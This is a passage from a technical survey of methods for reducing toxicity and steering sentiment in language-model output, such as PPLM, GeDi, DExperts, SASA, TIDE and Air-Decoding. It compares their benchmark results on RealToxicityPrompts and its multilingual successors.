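| Method | Continuations per prompt | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Risk per continuation, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
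| GPT-2, unchanged | 25 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| More training on clean text | 25 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 1.0% |
| More training on toxic text | 25 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 5.7% |
| "Nontoxic" control token | 25 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 2.3% |
| Word filter | 25 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 2.2% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 25 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 2.0% |
| PPLM | 10 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 1.8% |

### PPLM had fewer chances to fail

PPLM needed 14 seconds for each continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues tested it on 10,000 prompts and generated 10 continuations for each instead of 25. This gave PPLM fewer chances to produce a toxic text. If every prompt carried a 2.6% risk per continuation, an unchanged GPT-2 would score 1 − 0.974¹⁰, or about 0.23, with 10 continuations. Unequal risks would raise the score, so this is the lowest it could be. With the invented mixture of safe and risky prompts from earlier,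 it would be about 0.29.

PPLM's 0.17 should therefore be compared with a figure of at least 0.23, not 0.48. With 25 continuations, PPLM would have scored between 0.17 and 0.37, so we cannot tell whether it did better than the extra training on clean text, which scored 0.23. If all prompts were equally risky, the training on clean text would have done much better. The expected maximum toxicity has the same problem, since the highest of 10 scores tends to be lower than the highest of 25.

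The appendix to *RealToxicityPrompts* lists the 10 samples among PPLM's settings but does not correct for them. It also shows two other differences: PPLM ran on the medium-sized GPT-2, and it chose each token from the ten most probable ones instead of using nucleus sampling. The model size should not matter much, because the medium-sized GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.47 without steering. The researchers did not test an unsteered model with top-ten sampling, so the effect of that choice is unknown.

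In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested PPLM under the same conditions as its competitors, with nucleus sampling and 25 continuations per prompt. On 1,000 non-toxic prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.518, compared with 0.520 for plain GPT-2. They had chosen the step size after trying several on 20 prompts, and it was ten times as large as the one Gehman and colleagues had used, so the steering was not obviously too weak. It did change the text, raising perplexity from 25 to 33.

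This was not an exact repeat, because Liu and colleagues used the large version of GPT-2 and had to retrain PPLM's classifier to fit it. With 1,000 prompts, they could also have missed a real difference of about three percentage points by chance, but not a fall from 0.48 to 0.17. Dathathri and colleagues had reported a large drop, but they measured it with adversarial triggers. The evidence that PPLM reduces toxicity on ordinary web sentences is weak.

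Extra training on clean text did better, lowering the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.360 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. This reduction is smaller than the one in 2020, but both methods had the same number of attempts, and the extra training doesn't increase the time needed to generate text.

### Other languages

RealToxicityPrompts contains only English, and translating it does not give an equivalent test. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual model, reports translating English prompts chosen for being non-toxic. More of them scored as toxic in some other languages, including German and Korean. One reason is word order, since the first half of a Korean sentence may contain what English leaves until the end. Perspective API may also be stricter in one language than in another, and a translated test cannot separate these two effects.

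Two collections from 2024 avoid plain translation in different ways. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) presents 425,000 prompts that its authors took from web text in 17 languages. de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, had people rewrite English prompts so that they would have the same effect in 28 languages, a process called transcreation, and added some prompts about local sore points. A survey by Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, sets these beside the other successors:

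| Collection | Languages | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | English | 100,000 | Web sentences |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | 17 | 425,000 | Web text |
| RTP-LX | 28 | About 1,000 per language | People adapting English prompts or writing new ones |
| FrenchToxicityPrompts | French | 50,000 | Existing French text |
| TET | English | 2,546 | Real conversations with language models |

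The main finding of PolygloToxicityPrompts, as summarized by Dan and colleagues, is that toxicity tends to be higher in larger models and in languages with less available text. The finding about model size conflicts with the 2020 results, in which GPT-3 was no more toxic than a tiny GPT-2. The newer comparison deserves more weight because it covers 62 models, while the earlier one had five rows and models that had learned from different text. The finding does not imply that larger models are still more toxic after their developers have trained them to be polite.

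de Wynter and colleagues used their prompts mainly to test language models as judges. Ten models rated the toxicity of the texts, and they agreed poorly with human raters who were native speakers. The models missed subtle harm in particular, such as a condescending remark with no rude words in it. This matters for all the later tests that use a model in place of Perspective API.

A list of bad words is no better at identifying toxic text. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of models for Indian languages, used RTP-LX to test Hindi completions and found that a block list missed many toxic ones, because it contained mostly the basic forms of words and Hindi words change their endings. When GPT-4 rated the completions, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest share of toxic ones, at about 10%. Commercial services also blocked some of the prompts before they reached a model, so testing these services measures the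 filter as well as the model.

The choice of toxicity classifier can determine which languages researchers study. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used only 17 of the languages in RTP-LX because Perspective API did not support the others. If the pattern in PolygloToxicityPrompts holds for those other languages, their speakers may well face higher risks.

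Some newer tests no longer use unfinished sentences. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which covers Singapore's low-resource languages, prompts models to take part in a toxic conversation, write a toxic tweet or fill the gap in a hateful statement. These requests resemble what a malicious user would type into a chatbot, but they don't measure how often harmless prompts lead to toxic text.

### How recent models score

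Models with safety training do much better than GPT-2 did. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was already instruction-tuned. In English, the model produced harmful output for 2.3% of RTP-LX prompts and 4.8% of PolygloToxicityPrompts prompts. It did worse in languages with little training text.

The researchers then gave several versions of the model more safety training, each with a different choice of languages. On RTP-LX, the best version used only English examples. Its average rate was 1.6% in languages with plenty of training text and 1.0% in those with little, so training in English also helped in other languages. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, a version trained on several well-resourced languages did best. These percentages can't be compared with GPT-2's 0.48 because the prompts and counting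 methods differ. Results from a small Llama model also don't show how the largest chatbots behave.

The prompt still matters for current models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that toxic prompts were very likely to draw toxic responses from every model it tested, while non-toxic prompts mostly drew non-toxic ones. It uses the familiar names for its two metrics but describes toxicity probability as the average toxicity score, written as a percentage. By that definition, the example with prompts A, B and C would score 39% instead of 67%, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers define the metric the same way.

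They also need to check which prompts the researchers used. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) tests its method on 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts that were likely to lead to toxic text. Hard prompts are useful for comparing methods because even a good model fails on some of them, but they don't measure how often a model fails on ordinary prompts. A model that does badly on hard prompts may rarely produce offensive text in normal use.

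*TriEval* (2026) criticises RealToxicityPrompts for its old models and its dependence on Perspective API, whose scores can change between versions. It replaces that outside service with a language model as the judge. But models and people agreed only weakly on RTP-LX, which is a reason to check such a judge against human readers before trusting its scores.

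## 2020 to 2021: changing the probability of each next word

PPLM was slow because it ran several forward and backward passes through GPT-2 for every token. The methods of 2020 and 2021 adjust only the model's output probabilities. They raise the probabilities of next tokens that suit the requested attribute, lower the rest and sample from the result. This is a form of decoding-time control, which steers a model while it generates, without changing its weights. These methods work even on a model whose weights are secret, provided the owner reveals the probabilities.

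### Bayes' rule for a single token

The formula behind PPLM, p(x | a) ∝ p(a | x) × p(x), describes whole texts. A similar formula applies at each step:

P(next token | text, a) ∝ P(a | text with that token)^w × P(next token | text)

The language model supplies the last term. The first term is the probability that a text beginning this way will have the attribute a. Bayes' rule also divides by P(a | text), but that number is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when the program rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The exponent w is the control strength. Bayes' rule has w = 1, and higher values steer the text more strongly toward the attribute. In the cold soup example, w = 1 raised the chance that the waiter smiles from 0.30 to 0.77, and w = 2 would raise it to 0.96.

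If the first term were perfectly accurate, sampling tokens one at a time with w = 1 would produce exactly p(x | a). Each step multiplies the model's own probability by P(a | text with that token) / P(a | text). Each fraction's numerator is the next one's denominator, so over a whole text they cancel, leaving only the attribute's probability given the finished text divided by its probability given the bare prompt.

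No method computes the first term exactly, because it depends on every way the model might finish the text. Suppose the prompt is "Honestly, you are a" and the model gives "complete" and "good" a probability of 0.5 each, then goes on to write an insult 70% of the time after "complete" and 2% of the time after "good". The chances of a harmless text are then 0.30 and 0.98, and the formula cuts the probability of "complete" to 0.23. A classifier that scores only the words so far would rate both openings harmless and leave them at 0.5. It would change the probabilities one word later, when most of the likely words are insults and it must move the model much further from its ordinary behaviour.

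The opposite mistake is also possible. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, point out that a word may seem undesirable given the text so far but turn out harmless once the sentence is complete.

### Predicting how the text will end

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to estimate from the beginning of a text how likely the finished text is to have the requested attribute. They took finished texts with known labels, cut each one off after every token and gave each resulting piece the label of the finished text. For two of their three tasks, they used 10 million texts written by GPT-2, so the classifier learned from the endings GPT-2 tends to write.

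One task was to complete rhyming couplets. In one case, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, FUDGE wrote "pretty clear" rather than "clear" alone, which put the rhyme on the tenth. An automatic check of metre, rhyme and sentence ending passed 44% of FUDGE's lines and none from plain GPT-2 or PPLM.

Another task was to keep 420 short texts on an assigned topic, such as space or politics, given a list of words for each topic. Yang and Klein counted the related words that were not on the list. FUDGE averaged 0.59 per text, PPLM 0.48 and plain GPT-2 0.22. A simpler method, which added a fixed bonus to the listed words, averaged 0.14 because it often repeated those words instead of using related ones. It had no classifier, so comparing it with FUDGE does not isolate the benefit of looking ahead.

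Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute. Its classifier only estimates the first term, and to save time FUDGE considers only the 200 most probable tokens at each step. They did not test it on toxicity.

### Using a small language model as the classifier

An ordinary classifier must process each candidate token separately, which is expensive with a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, had already found a way around this. They trained a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on comments with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" label in front, much as Keskar and colleagues had trained CTRL with control codes. At each step, GeDi runs this small model twice, once with each label. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and Bayes' rule turns the two into a classification:

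P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / (P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic))

This version assumes that the two labels are equally common. If the text so far is equally likely under both, and a candidate token has a probability of 0.02 with the "non-toxic" label and 0.06 with the "toxic" one, the chance that the text with that token is non-toxic is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.06), or 0.25. GeDi adjusts the calculation for the length of the text, raises the result to the power w and multiplies it by the large model's probability. It also discards many of the tokens least likely to have the attribute.

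Comparing two labels also cancels whatever the labelled texts have in common. Krause and colleagues showed this by using a small model trained on film reviews to produce positive continuations of 50 openings from books. When the small model wrote the text itself, raters thought 55% to 61% of the continuations resembled film reviews. When it only guided the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, they thought 2% did.

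GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token with this large GPT-2, compared with 0.060 for the model alone and 3.1 for PPLM. In a detoxification test, people rated 100 texts per method from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). GeDi lowered the average toxicity rating from 1.45 to 1.17 and slightly raised the linguistic quality rating, from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token in these tests, so the results don't show how often GeDi would still produce toxic text with random sampling.

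### Asking the model for the unwanted text

Self-debiasing, the method of Schick and colleagues, needs no labelled examples and no second model. The program runs the language model once on the prompt and once on the prompt with an introduction such as "The following text contains a threat:". Words that become more likely after the introduction are probably threatening, so the program makes them less likely in the real text. For each word it calculates

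Δ = P(word | prompt) − P(word | introduction and prompt)

If Δ is zero or more, the word keeps its weight. If Δ is negative, the program multiplies the word's probability by e^(λΔ), where λ is the control strength. Suppose a word's probability is 0.10 after the prompt and 0.14 after the introduction, so Δ is −0.04. The word keeps 67% of its weight with λ = 10 and 14% with λ = 50.

Because Δ is a difference, not a ratio, the method barely lowers the weight of rare words. A word whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 after the introduction becomes ten times as likely, but it keeps 91% of its weight even with λ = 100.

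Schick and colleagues argue that introducing the text as "not racist", though it may seem simpler, would make the model drift towards the subject of race. They say people rarely describe a sentence this way unless it has something to do with race. Language models of the time also handled negation badly.

They tested the method on the largest GPT-2 with the 1,225 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, generating one 20-token continuation for each. The share of toxic continuations fell from 61% to 46% with λ = 10 and to 30% with λ = 100, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 21.4. Banning a list of words reduced the share to 45%. People who judged continuations of 100 of these prompts rated fewer as toxic than Perspective API did, but the share they rated toxic also fell, from 39% to 20%, with no loss of fluency.

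The method depends on how well the model recognises the attribute. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether texts were toxic, threatening or otherwise objectionable, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance and the largest was right 73% of the time. Each additional attribute also requires another run of the model. Steering sometimes has no effect. With λ = 10, a prompt that broke off in the middle of a quoted death threat led to the same repeated threat as it did without steering.

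### DExperts

In DExperts, Liu and colleagues used two extra models. The expert is a GPT-2 with further training on text that has the desired attribute, and the anti-expert is one with further training on text that lacks it. All three models compute logits for the next token, and the program combines them:

new probabilities = softmax(z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the control strength. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the formula can also be written as

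new probability ∝ base probability × (expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^α

An invented case with two tokens and α = 2 shows how hard this can push:

| Token | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Base × (expert / anti-expert)² | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.18 | 0.95 |

The base model preferred the first token, but its probability falls to about 5%. With α = 1 it would fall to 22%.

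Large ratios between the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities can make very unlikely tokens too likely. If the base model gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in a million and the expert gives it 100 times the probability that the anti-expert does, α = 2 multiplies its weight by 10,000, to 1%. DExperts therefore first removes unlikely tokens by applying nucleus sampling to the base model's probabilities, then uses the other two models to reweight only the tokens that remain. Even with this cutoff, setting α too high damages the text.

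DExperts and GeDi both compare two small models, but DExperts uses the ratio between them, which is the factor by which a token changes the odds of the desired attribute, whatever the odds were before. GeDi uses the probability of the attribute, which barely changes once it is close to 1. Suppose a text is 99% certain to be non-toxic and a candidate token divides the odds of that by five. The probability falls only to 95%. In GeDi, even with w = 30, the value that Krause and colleagues recommended, the token keeps 31% of its weight relative to a neutral one, leaving aside the adjustment for length. In DExperts with α = 2, it keeps 4%.

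### The toxicity experiment

Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half the raters had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no rater had called toxic. They used GPT-2 Large as the base model and tested the method on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with the same sampling settings as Gehman and colleagues.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
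|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25 | 0.09 |
| More training on clean text | 0.360 | 31 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small | 0.118 | 38 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large | 0.128 | 32 | 0.33 |

If all prompts carried the same risk, these figures would mean that 2.9% of continuations from GPT-2 were toxic, 1.0% from GeDi and 0.5% from DExperts (large). DExperts also kept its perplexity much closer to GPT-2's than GeDi did. "Small" and "large" refer to the expert and anti-expert, so steering models each one-sixth the size of the base model were enough to reduce toxicity, with some loss of fluency. PPLM took 25 seconds per continuation on the same machine.

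The anti-expert is the more important of the two steering models. When the expert generated text by itself, the toxicity probability was 0.464, not far below plain GPT-2's. The version with only an anti-expert uses the base model in place of the expert, so it needs no examples of harmless text. Its toxicity probability was lower than GeDi's.

Perspective API scored the results, and its owner, Jigsaw, had also released the comments used for training. The steering models could therefore have learned to avoid whatever Perspective scores as toxic, including harmless text in some dialects. Liu and colleagues also had people compare 960 pairs of continuations from 120 prompts, with three raters for each pair. The raters judged DExperts less toxic more often than each of its rivals. Against plain GPT-2, they judged it less toxic 10% more often than the reverse and found the two equally fluent. Raters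 saw single continuations, and in most pairs neither text can have been toxic, which may help explain why that margin is small next to the fall from 0.520 to 0.128.

People with a different idea of what counts as harmful would find it hard to collect 160,000 toxic comments, so Liu and colleagues tried smaller training sets. Training on about 650 comments took three minutes on one graphics processor, and DExperts then reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi had. DExperts also worked on Ada, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered only as an online service. Although the service provided the probabilities of only the top 100 tokens at each step, DExperts lowered the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111.

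### Reading toxicity from the model's own representations

Later researchers tried to do without the extra models. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, proposed SASA, which gets the attribute term from the language model itself. A model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, from which it computes the next logits. Ko and colleagues ran about two million labelled comments through the model and recorded this list at the end of each one. They then calculated the flat boundary that best separates toxic from harmless comments, which requires only the average of each group and the spread around the averages.

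During generation, SASA calculates where each likely next token would put the text relative to this boundary. It converts these distances into scores between 0 and 1 with softmax, multiplies the scores by a control strength β and adds the results to the logits. Ko and colleagues proved that this gives the best trade-off between the average score and the KL divergence from the original model. The proof covers one token at a time, so it does not show that the finished text is the best overall.

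Steering can change the probabilities drastically. In one example, it raises the probability of "even" from 0.04 to 0.99 and lowers that of "and" from 0.58 to 0. The KL divergence is about 3.1, compared with 0.48 in the example of the waiter and the cold soup.

They compared SASA with reward-augmented decoding (RAD), a 2023 method by Deng and Raffel in which a separate small model scores each candidate token. Both methods had β = 500, the strongest setting in the test:

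| Model and prompts | Toxicity probability, unsteered | With RAD | With SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic prompts | 0.191 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Llama-2-7b, non-toxic prompts | 0.190 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Llama-2-7b, hardest prompts | 0.974 | 0.499 | 0.447 |
| Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct, hardest prompts | 0.892 | not tested | 0.171 |

On non-toxic prompts, SASA's text was slightly less toxic than RAD's but had higher perplexity. SASA was much faster, however. The Llama-2 test took 2.9 hours without steering, 3.1 with SASA and 5.6 with RAD, although Ko and colleagues had not optimised the code for either method. Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct, in the last row, still produced toxic text for most of the hardest prompts despite its instruction tuning. SASA helped it more than it helped Llama-2, possibly because a tuned model represents toxicity more clearly.

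These results are not comparable with those for DExperts. On the same kind of prompts, unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 0.520 in 2021 and 0.191 here, and changes to Perspective API probably explain part of the gap. Those changes can't explain why the model's perplexity was 25 in the first test and 7 in the second, so the two teams must also have generated the text or calculated perplexity differently.

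### A retest at low temperature

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran several of these methods on 1,199 of the hardest prompts, with a temperature of 0.1 and three continuations per prompt. For GPT-2 Large, the toxicity probability was 0.639 without steering, 0.562 with DExperts and 0.250 with GeDi. The two methods ranked in the opposite order in the 2021 test.

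SASA had almost no effect. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that at low temperature one token has nearly all the probability, and SASA's adjustments are too weak to change that. DExperts may be limited by its own safeguard, which removes unlikely tokens and so leaves few alternatives when one token dominates. At a temperature of 1.0, SASA lowered the toxicity probability from 0.991 to 0.443 on GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.637 to 0.595 on the newer Qwen3-4B. A method tuned to one way of sampling can therefore fail under another, and many applications use low temperatures.

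### Adjusting the prompt instead of the probabilities

The method that Saglam and Kalogerias propose, TIDE, leaves the probabilities alone and changes how the model receives the prompt. A model converts each token of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers. TIDE searches for a slight change to these numbers that makes the continuation less toxic:

1. It generates a continuation and has Perspective API score it.
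2. It adds random noise to the embeddings in 8 or 16 different ways, then generates and scores a continuation for each.
3. It averages the noise patterns, weighting each by how much it raised or lowered the toxicity score, to estimate the direction in which toxicity rises fastest.
4. It moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5, up to ten times.

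The altered embeddings still correspond to the same words, so the text of the prompt doesn't change. The table shows toxicity probabilities on the hardest prompts at a temperature of 0.1, with β = 75 for SASA and RAD, and the average time per prompt.

| Model | Unsteered | SASA | RAD | TIDE | Seconds, RAD | Seconds, TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.639 | 0.630 | 0.066 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
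| Gemma 2-2B | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.085 | 0.002 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.295 | 0.290 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.617 | 0.631 | 0.098 | 0.060 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

TIDE's near-zero figures are partly due to its design. It keeps searching until Perspective API scores the text below 0.5, and the test uses the same service and threshold. Saglam and Kalogerias also compared TIDE with RAD at a similar perplexity, using Detoxify, an independent open-source classifier, to score the texts. The average highest score was 0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD on GPT-2 Large, and 0.123 and 0.127 on Llama. TIDE scored much lower than RAD only on Qwen, at 0.091 against 0.237, and modestly lower on Gemma.

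The TIDE experiments also omit an obvious baseline. TIDE generates and scores at least nine continuations for every step of its search, and a program could generate that many from the original prompt and keep the least toxic. In PPLM's sentiment test, selecting the best of ten continuations helped plain GPT-2 as much as steering did. Selection would help little at a temperature of 0.1, because the continuations would be too similar, but at 1.0 they vary widely. At that higher temperature, TIDE reached a toxicity probability of zero on both models tested, using 72 continuations per step and raising GPT-2's perplexity from 7.7 to 14.0.

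## 2021 to 2023: holding a sentiment when the prompt pulls the other way

A model is harder to steer towards cheerful text when the prompt is gloomy. In 2021, Liu and colleagues measured this by testing their steering method, DExperts, on prompts that GPT-2 tends to continue with the opposite of the requested sentiment. Most continuations of negative prompts stayed negative even when DExperts steered towards positive text. Later methods steer more strongly or more selectively, word by word, but strong steering can ruin the text or lead it away from the subject of the prompt.

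### Sorting prompts by what GPT-2 does with them

Liu and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings of 4 to 10 tokens from OpenWebText as prompts and had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times. A classifier trained on film reviews labelled every continuation positive or negative. They then built a neutral set of 5,000 prompts that had 12 or 13 positive continuations, a negative set of 2,500 that had none, and a positive set of 2,500 that had 24 or 25. A "negative" prompt is therefore one that GPT-2 continued negatively, regardless of the sentiment of the prompt itself.

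The researchers trained the expert and anti-expert on fewer than 5,000 film reviews each. To steer towards negative text, they reversed the sign of the control strength. They again generated 25 continuations per prompt and scored them with the same classifier, but ran PPLM on only a tenth of the prompts.

The table shows the percentage of continuations the classifier judged positive. Higher percentages are better in the positive-steering columns, and lower ones are better in the negative-steering column.

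| Method | Positive steering, neutral prompts | Positive steering, negative prompts | Perplexity | Negative steering, positive prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50 | 0 | 29 | 99 | 29 |
| PPLM | 53 | 9 | 142 | 90 | 182 |
| CTRL | 62 | 19 | 44 | 79 | 36 |
| More training on text with the sentiment | 77 | 14 | 31 | 87 | 33 |
| GeDi | 86 | 27 | 58 | 40 | 84 |
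| Expert writing alone | 80 | 44 | 64 | 62 | 65 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 61 | 4 | 46 | 94 | 44 |
| DExperts, large | 94 | 36 | 46 | 36 | 46 |

Used alone, the positive expert beat DExperts on negative prompts, but it tended to write about films whatever the subject. CTRL, by contrast, wrote fairly fluent text when continuing ordinary web sentences, but its rating codes, which came from product reviews, had little effect on the sentiment. Steering away from negative text without a positive expert hardly worked. The same approach had worked well against toxicity, which a text can avoid in many ways, but avoiding negative words does not make a text positive.

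Unsteered GPT-2 scores zero on the negative prompts because of how they were selected. A prompt with a 3% chance of a positive continuation will still produce 25 negative ones in a row almost half the time, so the negative set must contain many such prompts. On neutral prompts, DExperts raised the odds of a positive continuation from even to about 17 to 1. If it multiplied the odds by 17 after every prompt, a 3% chance would become about 35%, close to the measured 36%. Its effect on the odds may therefore have been just as strong after negative prompts, where the initial chance of a positive continuation was lower.

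Raising that 3% to 94% would require multiplying the odds by about 550. If each equal increase in control strength multiplied the odds by the same factor, the strength would have to more than double. Liu and colleagues chose a strength of 3.2 because, beyond it, each further gain in sentiment reduced fluency more.

Steering toward negative sentiment succeeded in 64% of continuations of positive prompts, while steering toward positive sentiment succeeded in 36% of continuations of negative prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that spoiling a positive opening is easier than redeeming a negative one. The way the prompts were selected may explain a little of the gap, since about a quarter of the positive prompts had one negative continuation among their 25, while none of the negative prompts had a positive one.

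The classifier was trained on the same film-review dataset as the expert and anti-expert, so it may have overrated DExperts. Human raters supported the ranking, however. When the models had to continue positive prompts with negative text, raters preferred DExperts to GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM and the model with more training in 62% to 78% of comparisons. GeDi came close on sentiment, but its text was much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

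### Attribute collapse

Increasing the control strength eventually degrades the text severely. PPLM showed this in 2019, and *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) named the failure "attribute collapse". In one example from the 2023 paper, DExperts steered the continuation of "The book" towards negative sentiment and produced little but variations on "waste of time".

They blame the way these methods weight words. Like GeDi, their method compares a model that writes positive text with one that writes negative text. Each is an unchanged GPT-2 with its own learned control prefix, trained on 5,000 film reviews. For the first word after the prompt, the weight is

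weight = P⁺ / (P⁺ + P⁻)

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the word's probabilities under the positive and negative models. As in GeDi, the control strength is the power to which the program raises this weight. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "The painting". The word "good" would be ungrammatical there and "of" would be fine, but "good" gets the much larger weight. Their remedy, attribute distribution reconstruction, replaces each probability P with −1 / ln P before calculating the weight:

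| Next word | P⁺ | P⁻ | Raw weight | −1 / ln P⁺ | −1 / ln P⁻ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.434 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| of | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.460 |

"Good" still has a larger weight than "of", but the difference is smaller. At a control strength of 10, the raw weights would favour "good" by a factor of about 7,000, and the new weights by a factor of about 40.

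The example does not fully explain the method, because Zhong and colleagues used a strength of 140 for sentiment, at which even the new weights would favour "good" by a factor of more than 10²². The effect on less common words may matter more. If a word has a probability of 0.0012 under the positive model and 0.0010 under the negative one, the raw formula at that strength favours it over an evenly balanced word by a factor of about 195,000, and the new formula by about 6. With the new formula, many ordinary words that lean slightly positive or negative would remain usable.

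Zhong and colleagues' measurement of the candidate words fits this explanation. They listed the 200 most probable next tokens after steering and counted how many were also in the top 200 for both plain GPT-2 and the attribute weights. At high steering strength, the overlap was about 10% with reconstruction and 1% without it. They acknowledge that they have not established the fundamental reason why reconstruction prevents collapse.

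They tested the method on the 15 bland openings from the PPLM sentiment experiment. For each opening, they generated 50 positive and 50 negative texts of 50 tokens. All four methods in the table steered GPT-2 Medium. Accuracy is the percentage of texts that a classifier trained on Yelp reviews labeled with the requested sentiment. People rated fluency and fit with the prompt from 1 to 5.

| Method | Accuracy | Perplexity | Fluency | Fit with the prompt |
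|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69.1% | 35 | 3.56 | 3.24 |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 170 | 2.60 | 3.47 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52 | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 27 | 3.96 | 3.85 |

GeDi's perplexity looks worse here than it needs to because Zhong and colleagues ran it at a strength of 160, over five times the value its developers recommended, and sampled from the top 200 tokens instead of using nucleus sampling. When Liu and colleagues tested it at the recommended strength, its perplexity was 58 for positive steering. The comparison of Air-Decoding with and without reconstruction is better evidence for the method, because only the version without reconstruction collapsed as the strength rose.

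None of the 15 openings opposed the requested sentiment. "The painting" and "The book" can lead to praise or criticism equally well, so the 96.8% is comparable to DExperts' 94% on neutral prompts, not to its 36% on negative ones.

### Amplifying a written instruction

A user can also ask for a sentiment in words, which requires no labelled reviews, but an ordinary instruction has no strength setting. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, added one by running the model twice for each token, once on the prompt alone and once with an instruction in front of it:

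new probability ∝ P(with instruction)^α × P(without instruction)^(1 − α)

With α = 1, this is the same as giving the instruction. Higher values exaggerate the instruction's effect, and negative values steer the text away from what it describes. In the cold soup example, the model gave "smiled" a probability of 0.30. If an instruction to be positive raised that to 0.45, α = 2 would raise it to 0.61.

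In the main sentiment test, Pei and colleagues cut 1,000 negative film reviews after 32 tokens and asked OPT-6.7B, a base model, to continue them positively for 64 tokens. They measured relevance by converting texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculating how similar the lists were.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, unsteered | 14.1% | 50 | 0.294 |
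| Instruction alone | 36.5% | 51 | 0.287 |
| FUDGE | 55.1% | 23 | 0.320 |
| PREADD, α = 2 | 62.4% | 67 | 0.258 |

When the researchers steered positive reviews towards negative sentiment, the instruction alone failed nearly two times out of three. Doubling its effect (α = 2) raised success to a peak of 63%, but success fell to 47% at α = 3. At α = 5 it was 48%, and perplexity had climbed from 68 to 194. The researchers attribute the breakdown to nonsensical tokens whose probability the method raises too far, and suggest removing unlikely tokens first, as DExperts does.

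These figures are less exact than they look. At α = 1 the success rate was 41%, but the same instruction used in the ordinary way scored 31%. The two should match, and with 1,000 reviews a gap that size is unlikely to be chance. PREADD's seven-point lead over FUDGE is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

An instruction to avoid something can backfire. On random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, telling OPT that the text was not toxic raised the average toxicity score from 0.152 to 0.200. Describing the text as toxic and setting the method's α to −1 lowered the score to 0.134.

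*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) showed that PREADD, DExperts and several other methods all combine models through a weighted sum of their log word probabilities. The resulting distribution has the smallest weighted total of KL divergences from those models. The paper also added a union operation, which takes the larger of two probabilities for each word. Subtracting a union can suppress some words and leave the others alone.

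For positive sentiment, they ran the model with a positive instruction and again with a negative one. With their setting of 0.96, the formula works out as follows:

- A word at least as likely under the positive instruction as under the negative one keeps its weight, P⁺.
- Any other word gets the weight P⁺ × (P⁺ / P⁻)²⁴.

A word that is 10% more likely under the negative instruction therefore keeps about a tenth of its weight. The weight doesn't change for words that favour neither sentiment, including many grammatical words.

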